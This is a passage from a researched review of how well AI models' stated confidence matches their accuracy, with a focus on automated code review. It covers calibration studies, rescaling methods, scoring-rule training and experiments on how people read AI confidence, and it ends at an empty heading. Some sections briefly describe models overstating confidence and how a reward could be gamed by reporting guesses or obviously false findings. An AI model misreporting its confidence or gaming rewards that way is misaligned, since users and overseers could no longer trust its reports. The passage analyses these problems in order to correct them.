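*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 8,000 text questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 1,000 questions with images from a similar benchmark, MMMU-Pro. On the text questions, answers with higher stated confidence were generally right more often. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, and several other models were strongly overconfident. On the image questions, where accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%, all eight models were overconfident on average. Sonnet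 5 overstated its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and the most overconfident model overstated its accuracy by 59.6.

### How a poorly calibrated rating can still help with checking

Choi and colleagues also show that a team can use badly calibrated ratings to estimate how accurate a model is without checking all of its output. Suppose a reviewer has produced 1,000 findings, 800 of them rated above 80% and 200 rated lower. The team picks 80 findings at random from the first group and 20 from the second, and has people check them. Of the 80, 72 are real (90%), and of the 20, 10 are real (50%). The team then weights each group by its share of all findings:

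estimated precision = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

The calculation uses the ratings only to sort the findings into groups, not as probabilities. Because the team samples at random within each group, the estimate is right on average however inflated the ratings are. If the team checked only the low-confidence findings, where most mistakes should be, it would miss every mistake among the high-confidence findings.

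Choi and colleagues simulated such checks thousands of times on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, where they already knew that 80.54% were right. With 200 checks divided in proportion to group size, the estimate was typically off by 2.46 points. When every group got the same number of checks, it was off by 4.56 points, because most answers were in one or two large groups that got too few checks.

The method is modestly more accurate than ordinary random sampling. By the standard formula, 200 answers drawn at random without grouping would give an error of about 2.8 points, and it would take about 250 answers to match the method's 2.46. A team that skips the grouping therefore loses little accuracy, and one that splits its checks equally between the groups would have been better off ignoring the ratings.

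### Tests on grading, paper reviewing and code

Grading resembles code review more than answering exam questions does, because the model judges whether someone else's work meets a requirement. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), seven models judged, yes or no, whether about 22,800 student answers in chemistry, general science and electronics each satisfied an item on the marking scheme. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the model's own score from 1 to 10, the agreement among five runs, and the probability of the "yes" or "no" token.

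| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (larger models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.166 | 0.223 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.62 to 0.66 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability or agreement across five runs, and it needed only one run. It wasn't clearly the best at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, because token probability had a higher AUROC on two of the three datasets for the larger models. Agreement did badly on both calibration and AUROC. Five runs can only produce an agreement of 60%, 80% or 100%, and 89.5% of the verdicts were unanimous. Since the graders were wrong about a quarter of the time, the five runs must often have agreed on a wrong verdict.

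Even the stated ratings were not very informative. On the chemistry answers, the larger models were right 74.2% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.209. If they had stated 74% for every answer, they would have had a better score, about 0.19. Stating their average accuracy for every answer would also have scored better on the other two datasets. The comparison is not quite fair, because someone would have to measure a model's accuracy before the model could state it. But it means the models lost more by being miscalibrated than they gained by rating some answers higher than others.

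The weak discrimination limits how many grades a school could accept automatically. If the school tolerates errors in at most 10% of the accepted grades, it could use the larger models' stated confidence to accept 31.0% of the general science verdicts, 16.6% of the electronics verdicts and only 3.8% of the chemistry verdicts. A person would have to grade the rest.

The evidence from paper reviewing is harder to interpret. Academic conferences ask human reviewers to score each paper and say how confident they are. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models do the same for 898 papers. Most models gave confidence scores about 0.3 to 0.8 points above the human average, and for two Qwen models the difference sometimes exceeded 1 point. The paper notes that even models that rated papers more harshly than the human reviewers did could be more confident. But this comparison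 doesn't measure whether either group's confidence matched its accuracy, so the models may be overconfident or the human reviewers may be underconfident.

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) comes closer to a real test, because it compares nine models' confidence with how far their scores were from human scores. The models read the full papers and stated a confidence of 8 to 9 out of 10 almost regardless of how wrong their scores were. Their scores were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average for papers that people had rated 0 to 3, and by about 1 point or less for papers rated 7 to 10, largely because the models gave high scores to nearly everything. A useful confidence rating would have been much lower for the weak papers.

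For code, Paina and colleagues had every agent rate its confidence in each finding, under the strict rubric that warned against marking too many High. They don't report precision by confidence level, so their results don't show whether High findings were right more often than Low ones. The nearest substitute is agreement between repeated runs, which isn't a stated confidence and only weakly predicted which findings matched a maintainer's fix.

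None of these studies shows whether code review findings given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The exam and grading results are the best guide, but a model that does well on one task may not do well on another. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated model on the text questions. When Paina and colleagues had a panel of models check 100 findings from each of nine agents, the panel upheld 64% of Sonnet 5's findings, the lowest share, and 95% of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet 5 may have stated suitably low confidence in its weaker findings, but the published results don't show whether it did.

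### Why the results differ

Part of the variation comes from task difficulty, even for a single model. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best calibration on text questions but a 10-point calibration gap on image questions. If the LifeEval pattern holds for code, a reviewer that is well calibrated on small scripts will be overconfident on a large system with many interacting services. An average over both would look better than either, because underconfidence on the easy findings would partly cancel overconfidence on the hard ones.

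Newer and larger models tend to do better, with exceptions. In each family that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, the larger model of a generation had the better Brier score. More reasoning also helped GPT-5, which scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Some of this improvement may be due to higher accuracy. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, did worse than the company's previous generation. In the grading study, larger models had a better ECE for stated confidence (0.142 versus 0.197 for smaller ones), but the ECE for token probability got worse with size on two of the three datasets. A team therefore can't assume that its confidence cut-off will still work after the vendor switches to a newer model.

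The way researchers ask for confidence also matters. Michael and colleagues told models to reason step by step and, on multiple-choice questions, to give a probability for every option, which makes a model consider how it could be wrong. Choi and colleagues asked for one probability and a justification of at most 30 words. No study varied only this part of the prompt, so its share of the difference in results is unknown.

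Michael and colleagues ran into a problem with reading token probabilities after a model has reasoned. If the model has already written "the answer should be C", it will almost certainly answer "C", whether or not C is correct. The probability then mostly reflects the model's consistency with its own text. This may also partly explain why token probability was poorly calibrated in the grading study.

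Models also use only a small part of the scale when they state their confidence as a number. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' ratings were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. In the grading study, 86% of the stated and token-based ratings were above 0.8, and fewer than 1% were below 0.2. A cut-off at 50% would have removed almost nothing, so Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend basing cut-offs on the ratings a model actually produces.

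Studies also differ in how they treat refusals to answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted refusals as random guesses with 25% confidence, since leaving them out would favor models that refuse hard questions. Michael and colleagues left out unusable replies, including 54 in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Leaving out these expressions of doubt may make models look more overconfident than they are.

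The last source of variation is the answer key, meaning the judgements that researchers treat as correct. Multiple-choice questions have fairly reliable keys, but reviews often don't. Choi and colleagues give a formula for what an imperfect checker does to measured accuracy:

measured accuracy = s × true accuracy + f × (1 − true accuracy)

Here s is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Paina and colleagues' panel shows how much this can matter. Of the 131 findings that both the panel and a human researcher decided, the researcher judged 103 to be real and 28 to be false. The panel accepted all 103, so s is 1, but it also accepted 9 of the 28, so f is 0.32:

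measured accuracy = 1 × 0.786 + 0.32 × 0.214 = 0.855

Precision was therefore about 85% by the panel's verdicts and 79% by the researcher's. If the researcher was right, an agent that stated 85% confidence in every finding would be overconfident by about 6 points, even though it would look perfectly calibrated by the panel's verdicts. The researcher could also be wrong, and was unsure about 43 of the 180 findings examined.

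A team can reverse the formula to correct a checker's figure, but it needs human labels to estimate s and f. Choi and colleagues calculated whether this would take fewer labels than having people check a random sample of answers. It would in only 6 of the 56 pairings of a model with a checker for the text questions, and in none for the image questions. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 70% of the answers to image questions but accepted 40% of the wrong answers.

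The definition of "real" matters far more than the checker's errors. Suppose Paina and colleagues had counted only bugs that maintainers fixed within the 18 months. By that measure, precision never exceeded 8.1%, so the agent that stated 85% would appear overconfident by about 77 points or more. They estimate that even an ideal agent, which reported exactly the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would reach a precision of only 26% to 47%, because many of those fixes had not happened yet. The list of fixed bugs also contains mistakes. Of 100 entries checked, a person rejected 12 and a model rejected 17, but only 6 were rejected by both.

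Before a team measures its reviewer's calibration, it has to decide what the confidence rating should predict. If 90% is the chance that the bug exists, the team should try to reproduce a random sample of findings. If it is the chance that the maintainers will want to fix the bug, the team should ask them about the sample. Counting fixes after a few months instead would make almost any reviewer look overconfident.

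## Why do models overstate their confidence, and what corrects it?

AI developers say they want their models to express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks the model to admit when it doesn't know something and to be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has.

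A ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it stops hedging. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.2 and −1 points. An answer with probability q of being right then scores 2q − 1 points on average if the model is confident and q − 0.2 if it hedges, so confidence scores higher only when q is above 80%. If a confident wrong answer lost 0.3 points instead of 1, the ranking would stay the same, but the threshold would fall to 33%.

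### How training affects confidence

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests and reply as an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how instruction tuning affects calibration by comparing six open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B) with their versions from before instruction tuning.

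On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, instruction tuning raised models' average accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised the average calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format that assistants normally use raised the ECE to 0.22. The models were even worse calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, with an average ECE of 0.39 before instruction tuning and 0.61 after it, in the chat format.

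One likely cause of overconfidence is a training reward that depends only on whether an answer is right. Suppose a training program gives a reviewer 1 point for each real finding and 0 for each false one. A finding with a 60% chance of being real earns 0.6 points on average whether the reviewer states 60% or 99% confidence, so the reward doesn't discourage overstatement. Withholding a finding earns nothing, so the reviewer also gains by reporting every guess.

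Human preferences may push confidence up further. Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then use it to score the main model's output. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that such reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

These causes are plausible for commercial reviewers, but their makers rarely publish the rewards they use in training. Instruction tuning doesn't always lead to overconfidence, since Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in the exam-style tests described earlier.

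### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model rates an answer higher when the answer appears to be its own. Chat transcripts mark each message as coming from the user or the assistant, so the researchers could attribute the same answer to either one. In one version of each transcript, the user asked a question, the assistant's message gave an answer, and the user then asked how confident the model was. In the other version, the user's message contained both the question and the same answer. They did this with all four options for every question, so the model often saw an answer attributed to it that it would not have chosen.

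The models were more confident in answers that appeared under their own name. The gap in confidence averaged 15.8 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of the token "true", 18.1 when the model wrote a percentage, and 26.8 when it picked one of seven levels from "very low" to "very high". The 26.8 is an average, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as "up to 26%". With the seven levels, the gap ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46.1 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, had a gap of 11.2 points with percentages and 22.2 with the seven levels.

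Deference to the user alone doesn't explain the gap, because it would have produced a gap in the opposite direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The same pattern appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions, but the researchers didn't test code review.

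### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. This list can be pictured as a point in space. Researchers can look for a direction in that space along which some property increases, such as the model's chance of answering correctly. They do this by fitting a simple linear formula, called a probe, to many examples.

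Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had a model answer each question 50 times, with no mention of confidence, to measure how often it was right. A probe on the activations from just before the model answered predicted this accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B. They then asked the model only how confident it was that it could answer correctly, and fitted a second probe to predict the number it stated.

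If the model based its stated confidence on its internal signal of accuracy, the two probes should point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity would be 1 if the directions were identical and 0 if they were at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, which is about what two random directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions. The model had usable information about its own accuracy, but its stated confidence mostly reflected something else.

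The result depends on the method, though. When Miao and Ungar compared average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy, the similarity reached 0.26. It fell to −0.63 when a single prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. They attribute the drop to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, so the model can't have worked through the problem by then. The instruction to do both tasks may have been enough to cause the drop.

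In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with a further check on Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one, left the rest of the transcript unchanged, and measured how strongly the model now favoured high numbers over low ones. They then took the cases where confidence dropped sharply and traced which components caused the difference.

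A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the preference for high numbers. In Qwen2.5-3B, Zhao and colleagues cut 3,000 of the roughly 528,000 connections between components, and the preference fell by 75% to 79%. Many of the same components turned up across three sets of questions. When the researchers weakened the signal from the top ten components while the model stated its confidence, the expected calibration error on PopQA questions fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B. The gains on MMLU were smaller.

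In one question from a control test, the model was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and wrongly answered "architect". Replacing this with the correct answer, "politician", lowered its confidence, but so did replacing it with "priest" or even "board game". On average, wrong replacements lowered confidence about as much as right ones. The components therefore seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true. All these replacements appeared in the assistant's message, so the own-answer effect can't be entirely due to which speaker the answer is attributed to.

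These are small models answering short questions, and nobody knows whether a large commercial model rates a bug report the same way. If it does, telling the model to be careful may not help much, because the information that would improve the stated number has little effect on it.

### Asking for confidence differently

The easiest correction is to show the model its own finding as if someone else had written it. A program can paste each finding into a new conversation as a colleague's comment and ask how likely it is to be real. This takes one extra request per finding and requires no labelled data or access to the model's internals. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models and found that moving the answer into the user's message lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they asked for confidence.

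This improvement may overstate the benefit. Three of the four options were always wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The models were still overconfident after the change, since their ratings for each question's four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average instead of 100%. Confidence fell for right answers as well as wrong ones, so a reviewer that already states too little confidence could get worse.

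Miao and Ungar's results are also a reason to ask for confidence in a separate request. Review tools often have the model write the finding and its rating together, as in OpenAI's Codex guide. The evidence that this harms the rating comes from three small models, but a team can easily test for the same effect in its own reviewer.

Repeated sampling means running the model several times and using the agreement between runs as the confidence rating. It needs no labels, but it takes several times the computing power and a way to recognise the same finding in different words. As the grading study showed, it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

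*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an apparently much better result, but its score requires an answer key, which a team reviewing new code doesn't have. The score was the number of samples, out of ten from Gemma 3 4B, that matched the answer key, so it measured how often the model was right rather than how often it agreed with itself. It separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

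### Rescaling on labelled outcomes

A team that has recorded which past findings were real can correct the ratings without changing the model. Platt scaling, a standard method, converts a raw score s into a probability:

P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × s + β))

The team fits w and β to its past outcomes. Suppose it gets w = 4 and β = −3. A stated confidence of 0.9 then becomes 0.65, 0.7 becomes 0.45, and 0.5 becomes 0.27. As long as w is positive, the findings stay in the same order, so Platt scaling improves calibration but not discrimination. If the raw ratings don't help separate real findings from false ones, w is near zero and every finding gets roughly the same probability.

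Zhao and colleagues compared Platt scaling with their own method of adjusting model components. Platt scaling had the lower expected calibration error in all four comparisons, at 0.008 to 0.036, against 0.020 to 0.103 for the best component adjustment. It used the correct answers to half of the questions, but choosing the best strength for the component adjustment also requires labels. A team that has labelled findings and only wants better-calibrated confidence scores therefore has little reason to alter the model's internals.

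### Rescaling confidence in code revisions

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to code review. A code revision is an edit to existing code, like the fixes that many automated reviewers suggest. The study covered 777 bugs and 1,041 security flaws that a static analyser had flagged, and 900 review comments in which the reviewer asked for a change. Fourteen open models, released in 2023 or 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, wrote a revision for each.

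Lin and colleagues used three definitions of a correct revision. An exact match is identical to the reference fix, apart from spacing. Edit progress accepts any revision that brings the code closer to the reference fix, even if the code still doesn't work. For example, if the original code is ten edits away from the reference and the revision is four away, the progress is 60%. For security flaws, a third definition requires the revision to remove the static analyser's warning without triggering a new one.

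Lin and colleagues measured confidence using the probabilities of the tokens in the revision. The usual score averages all of them, but most tokens in a revision just repeat existing code, so their probabilities are high whether or not the fix is right. Suppose a revision has 50 tokens, 49 with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.30, where the model had to choose between "<" and "<=". The average is 0.98, which hides the doubtful choice, while the lowest token probability is 0.30. They call scores that focus on the doubtful tokens fine-grained. Besides the lowest probability, they tried the average of the few lowest and a score that gives more weight to tokens that strongly influence later ones.

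They then applied Platt scaling to each score, using between 1,600 and 2,000 labelled examples per task. For scores averaged over the whole revision, the scaling often gave every revision almost the same probability. The lowest token probability did better overall. For exact matches on bugs, its rescaled ratings spread over five to nine of the ten confidence bins, compared with one to three for the averages.

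The Brier score, where lower is better, shows how much the ratings helped. The table compares two of the models with a program that always gives the overall share of correct revisions as its confidence. The last two columns show scores after Platt scaling, the first using the geometric mean of all the token probabilities and the second using only the lowest.

| Model and definition of correct | Share correct | Same number every time | Average of all tokens | Lowest token |
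|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, bug fix is an exact match | 34.5% | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, bug fix is an exact match | 28.8% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, security fix passes checks | 72.9% | 0.20 | Almost the same number for all | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, security fix passes checks | 66.0% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The lowest token probability helps predict whether a fix will be an exact match, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a security fix will pass the checks, even though the ECE in the two security rows is only 0.05 and 0.07. The security result is more worrying for a reviewer because a developer usually wants to know whether a fix works, not whether it is identical to someone else's.

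Revisions based on review comments were harder to calibrate. When the lowest token probability was the raw score and one formula rescaled it for the whole task, the ECE was as high as 0.21 for exact matches and 0.26 for edit progress. Lin and colleagues compared this single formula, which they call global Platt scaling, with local Platt scaling, which groups similar revisions by content and raw score and fits a separate w and β for each group. A revision that fits no group either gets the global formula or keeps its raw score.

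Local scaling reduced the ECE for edit progress from 0.24 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-LLM-67B and from 0.25 to 0.10 for CodeLlama-7B. It helped less on bugs and security flaws, where global scaling already worked fairly well. For exact matches on review comments, it worsened one small model's ECE from 0.06 to 0.10. The researchers seem to have chosen the grouping settings using the same metrics they report, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

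Part of the problem with review comments may come from a mismatch between the data used for fitting and testing. The researchers fitted the formula for review comments on one dataset and tested it on another, which they had also reworded, whereas for bugs and security flaws both sets of examples came from the same benchmark. With the average of all tokens, global scaling placed all of CodeLlama-70B's revisions in two of the ten bins, yet the ECE for exact matches was 0.31. Ratings that vary so little can be that far off on average only if the share of correct revisions differed greatly between the two datasets. A team should therefore fit the formula on its own recent findings and check it again whenever the model or code base changes.

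The method also requires access to token probabilities, and it rates the fix rather than the finding. In a prose comment, a token may have a low probability only because the sentence could be worded well in several ways. The review-comment task has a milder form of this problem, because several different edits could satisfy the same comment. On that task, averages over the whole revision were better at ranking right revisions above wrong ones than the fine-grained scores were.

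### Training with a proper scoring rule

Developers who can train the model can reward honest probabilities directly with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score, used as a penalty, is one such rule. By the formula in the previous section, a reviewer that states probability p for a finding whose true probability of being real is q has an expected penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. If a finding has a 70% chance of being real, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.27 for stating 95%.

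Some penalties that look reasonable would teach overconfidence. If the developer used the plain distance between p and the outcome, the expected penalty for the same finding would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when the reviewer states 100%. The logarithmic penalty that developers use to train models to predict text is proper, which helps explain why token probabilities are well calibrated before instruction tuning.

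The Brier penalty isn't enough by itself, because a reviewer could avoid it completely by reporting obviously false findings and rating them 0%. The developer can add a point for each real finding:

reward = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 for a real finding and 0 for a false one. With an honest rating, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q), or q², so findings that are more likely to be real earn more. But q² is never negative, so wild guesses would still earn a little. Subtracting 0.25 for each finding would make a finding worth reporting only if it had more than a 50% chance of being real.

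Training like this needs many findings with known outcomes, including plenty of false ones. Cacioli's experiment shows why the false ones matter, although it trained Gemma 3 4B to copy target ratings and did not use a scoring rule. The targets were based on how many of ten sampled answers to each trivia question were right. The preregistered study plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high. The model learned to state high confidence regardless, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

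Cacioli then added the questions that the model usually got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. This second attempt wasn't part of the registered plan, so it needs replication. The trained model rated almost every answer either 95% or 5%. Answers rated 95% were right 77% of the time, and those rated 5% were right 22% of the time. Platt scaling could easily correct these ratings. But the model's accuracy on trivia questions also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training changed its answers as well as its ratings.

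### Having a second model check the findings

A second model checking a finding didn't write it, so it shouldn't favour it as its own. But it may miss the same problems as the first model, and if it sees only the comment and the edited lines, it also lacks the surrounding code.

CRJudgeBench tests whether automated judges can recognise untrustworthy code review comments, and the strongest baseline caught only 20.77% of them. If a reviewer posted 100 comments and 30 were untrustworthy, a judge with that catch rate would remove about 6 of the 30. Even if it never rejected a good comment, the share of trustworthy comments would rise only from 70% to about 75%. If it also rejected a few good comments, it could easily do more harm than good.

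Paina and colleagues' panel did much better, rejecting 68% of the findings that a human researcher considered false and none of those the researcher considered real. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the comments differ and the panel's figure leaves out undecided cases. Still, telling the panel to write a proof of concept for each bug probably helped. A fair test would compare the same judges with and without the ability to run code.

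### Running the code

When a program crashes on a particular input, the evidence doesn't depend on how confident a model sounds. Suppose half of a reviewer's findings are real, and an attempt to reproduce a finding succeeds for 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, a successful attempt raises the chance that the finding is real from 50% to 94%:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.94

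A failed attempt to reproduce a finding lowers the probability that it is real to 17%, or about one in six. A real bug might fail to reproduce because it needs unusual timing or a certain database, or because the model wrote a bad test. These rates are made up, and a team would have to measure its own.

A successful attempt can also mislead. A model may write a test that calls a function with an input the rest of the program never passes it, or that uses a fake version of the component that would have blocked the problem. A person or another program still has to check that the test runs the real code realistically.

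Passing an automatic check proves only what the check tests. In Lin and colleagues' study, 72.9% of Llama-3.1-70B's security fixes passed the static analyser's checks, but only 9.7% matched the reference fix. Many of the fixes that passed without matching may be good alternatives, but some may have removed the warning without fixing the flaw. A test that reproduces the attack before the fix but not afterwards would be stronger evidence, especially if the project's existing tests still pass. Some review comments, such as that a function is hard to read or a design will be difficult to extend, can't be tested this way because there is nothing to reproduce.

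## How do people respond when an AI shows its confidence?

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence rating doesn't help people who ignore or misread it. To study how people use these ratings, researchers show them an AI's answer and its confidence, then record whether they accept the answer. None of the experiments in this section involved code review. Almost all had people with no special expertise do short online tasks, such as guessing a stranger's income, so they are better evidence of how people read a percentage than of how a programmer would handle a bug report.

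### Two early experiments

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave 72 online workers eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker then chose whether to keep their own prediction or use the AI's. Half of the workers also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. These figures were accurate because the model was well calibrated.

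Workers who saw the AI's confidence scores relied on it much more when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see the scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level. Seeing the scores therefore helped workers match their reliance to the AI's reliability in each case, but it did not make their final predictions more accurate.

This is probably because the workers and the AI did poorly on the same cases. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. When the AI's confidence was high, the workers usually agreed with it already, so relying on it more changed few answers. When its confidence was low, the workers' own answers were no better than the AI's.

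A confidence rating should help more when the person knows something the AI doesn't. A programmer may know, for example, that earlier code already blocks the attack described in a finding. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this kind of advantage by hiding marital status from the AI in half of the conditions and telling the workers in those conditions that the AI didn't have it. This did not change how often workers relied on the AI. But the AI was only about one percentage point less accurate without marital status, so knowing it gave the workers very little advantage.

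*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared a model's confidence with two other kinds of evidence about the model. Online workers made 40 predictions about whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. They knew from the start how accurate the model had been on earlier data (its stated accuracy), and they saw its confidence in each prediction. After the first 20, they also knew how well it had done in practice (its observed accuracy).

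Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's confidence affected how likely people thought it was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed its predictions or how much they said they trusted it. The model's stated accuracy and observed accuracy both affected all of these, and observed accuracy generally mattered more than confidence except for people's belief that the model was right. In a supplementary analysis, confidence had an effect size of 0.111 on that belief but no more than 0.005 on either measure of behaviour. Stated accuracy also had small effects on behaviour, at 0.007 and 0.008.

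Differences in design may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of the income experiment. Each speed-dating participant worked with a model whose confidence was generally high or generally low, so the ratings did little to help them decide which predictions to accept. In the income experiment, confidence varied from case to case. A programmer whose automated reviewer marks nearly every finding "High" is in the same position as the speed-dating participants, and will probably judge the reviewer by its track record rather than its ratings.

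A short track record can mislead, though. A model that is right 80% of the time will, by chance, get 14 or fewer out of 20 predictions right about one time in five. Someone who has seen only those 20 could easily conclude that a good model is mediocre.

### Can people learn to correct an AI's confidence?

If an AI always overstates its confidence, people might learn to discount the confidence it reports. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. In each of 50 trials, a participant watched moving coloured dots for one second. The participant then saw which colour the AI thought had the most dots, with its confidence to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the AI was right. The program immediately showed whether that judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence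 figures meant.

The AI was right in half of the trials. Each participant saw one of four confidence patterns. The typical confidence figures in the table follow from the settings the researchers used to generate the ratings. The last two columns show how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Confidence pattern | Typical confidence when the AI was right | Typical confidence when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
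|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to handle the overconfident and underconfident AIs as well as they handled the standard one. Overreliance also fell, with people accepting 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

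The reversed pattern, where higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right as a non-learner. With the reversed AI, 44% of people were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% for the other patterns. Each pattern had roughly 50 participants, so the 44% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The average late accuracy of 69% therefore combines people who worked out the reversal with people who were still close to guessing.

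It would be unusual for a reviewer's high-confidence findings to be wrong more often than its low-confidence ones overall, but this could happen for one kind of finding. For example, a model might be most confident about code that looks like a famous vulnerability, in a project that already guards against that vulnerability everywhere. Programmers there might learn to ignore the rating, as the non-learners did, without learning that highly rated findings were more likely to be wrong.

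### A model of how people read confidence

Li and Steyvers also built a mathematical model of this learning. It uses log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of log(9), or about 2.20. If the AI displays confidence c, the model assumes that a person perceives a probability v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

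The intercept b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and the slope w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts the AI's stated confidence exactly as given.

On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. For a displayed confidence of 50%, the right-hand side is 0.60 + 0.69 × 0 = 0.60, which converts to a probability of about 65%. For 90%, it is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or about 89%. For 10%, it is −0.92, or about 29%. The average newcomer therefore took high ratings almost literally but trusted the AI too much when its rating was low. This would matter in code review, where a 10% rating is meant to mark a probable false alarm.

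However, participants' starting slopes had a standard deviation of 1.8, more than twice their average, so at first many participants probably read the figures quite differently from this average person.

After each trial, the model updates both numbers according to how surprising the outcome was. With g = 1 if the AI was right and g = 0 if it was wrong:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α′ × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

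The learning rates α and α′ set the size of each update and can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong. For people with the overconfident AI, the estimated rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. If an average newcomer sees this AI make a mistake at 90% confidence, b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. The person then becomes more sceptical of everything the AI reports, including answers it is unsure about. They read a displayed 90% as 82%, and a displayed 50% as 55% instead of 65%.

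By the end of the 50 trials, people with the overconfident AI had an average b of −1.9 and a w of about 2.8. With those values, a person reads a displayed 50% as 13% and a displayed 90% as 99%. These readings suited this AI, which was almost always wrong when it displayed 50% and right when it displayed 90%.

The model is a good summary of how people in this experiment changed on average, though its predictions matched only 75% of participants' decisions.

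### Would this learning carry over to code review?

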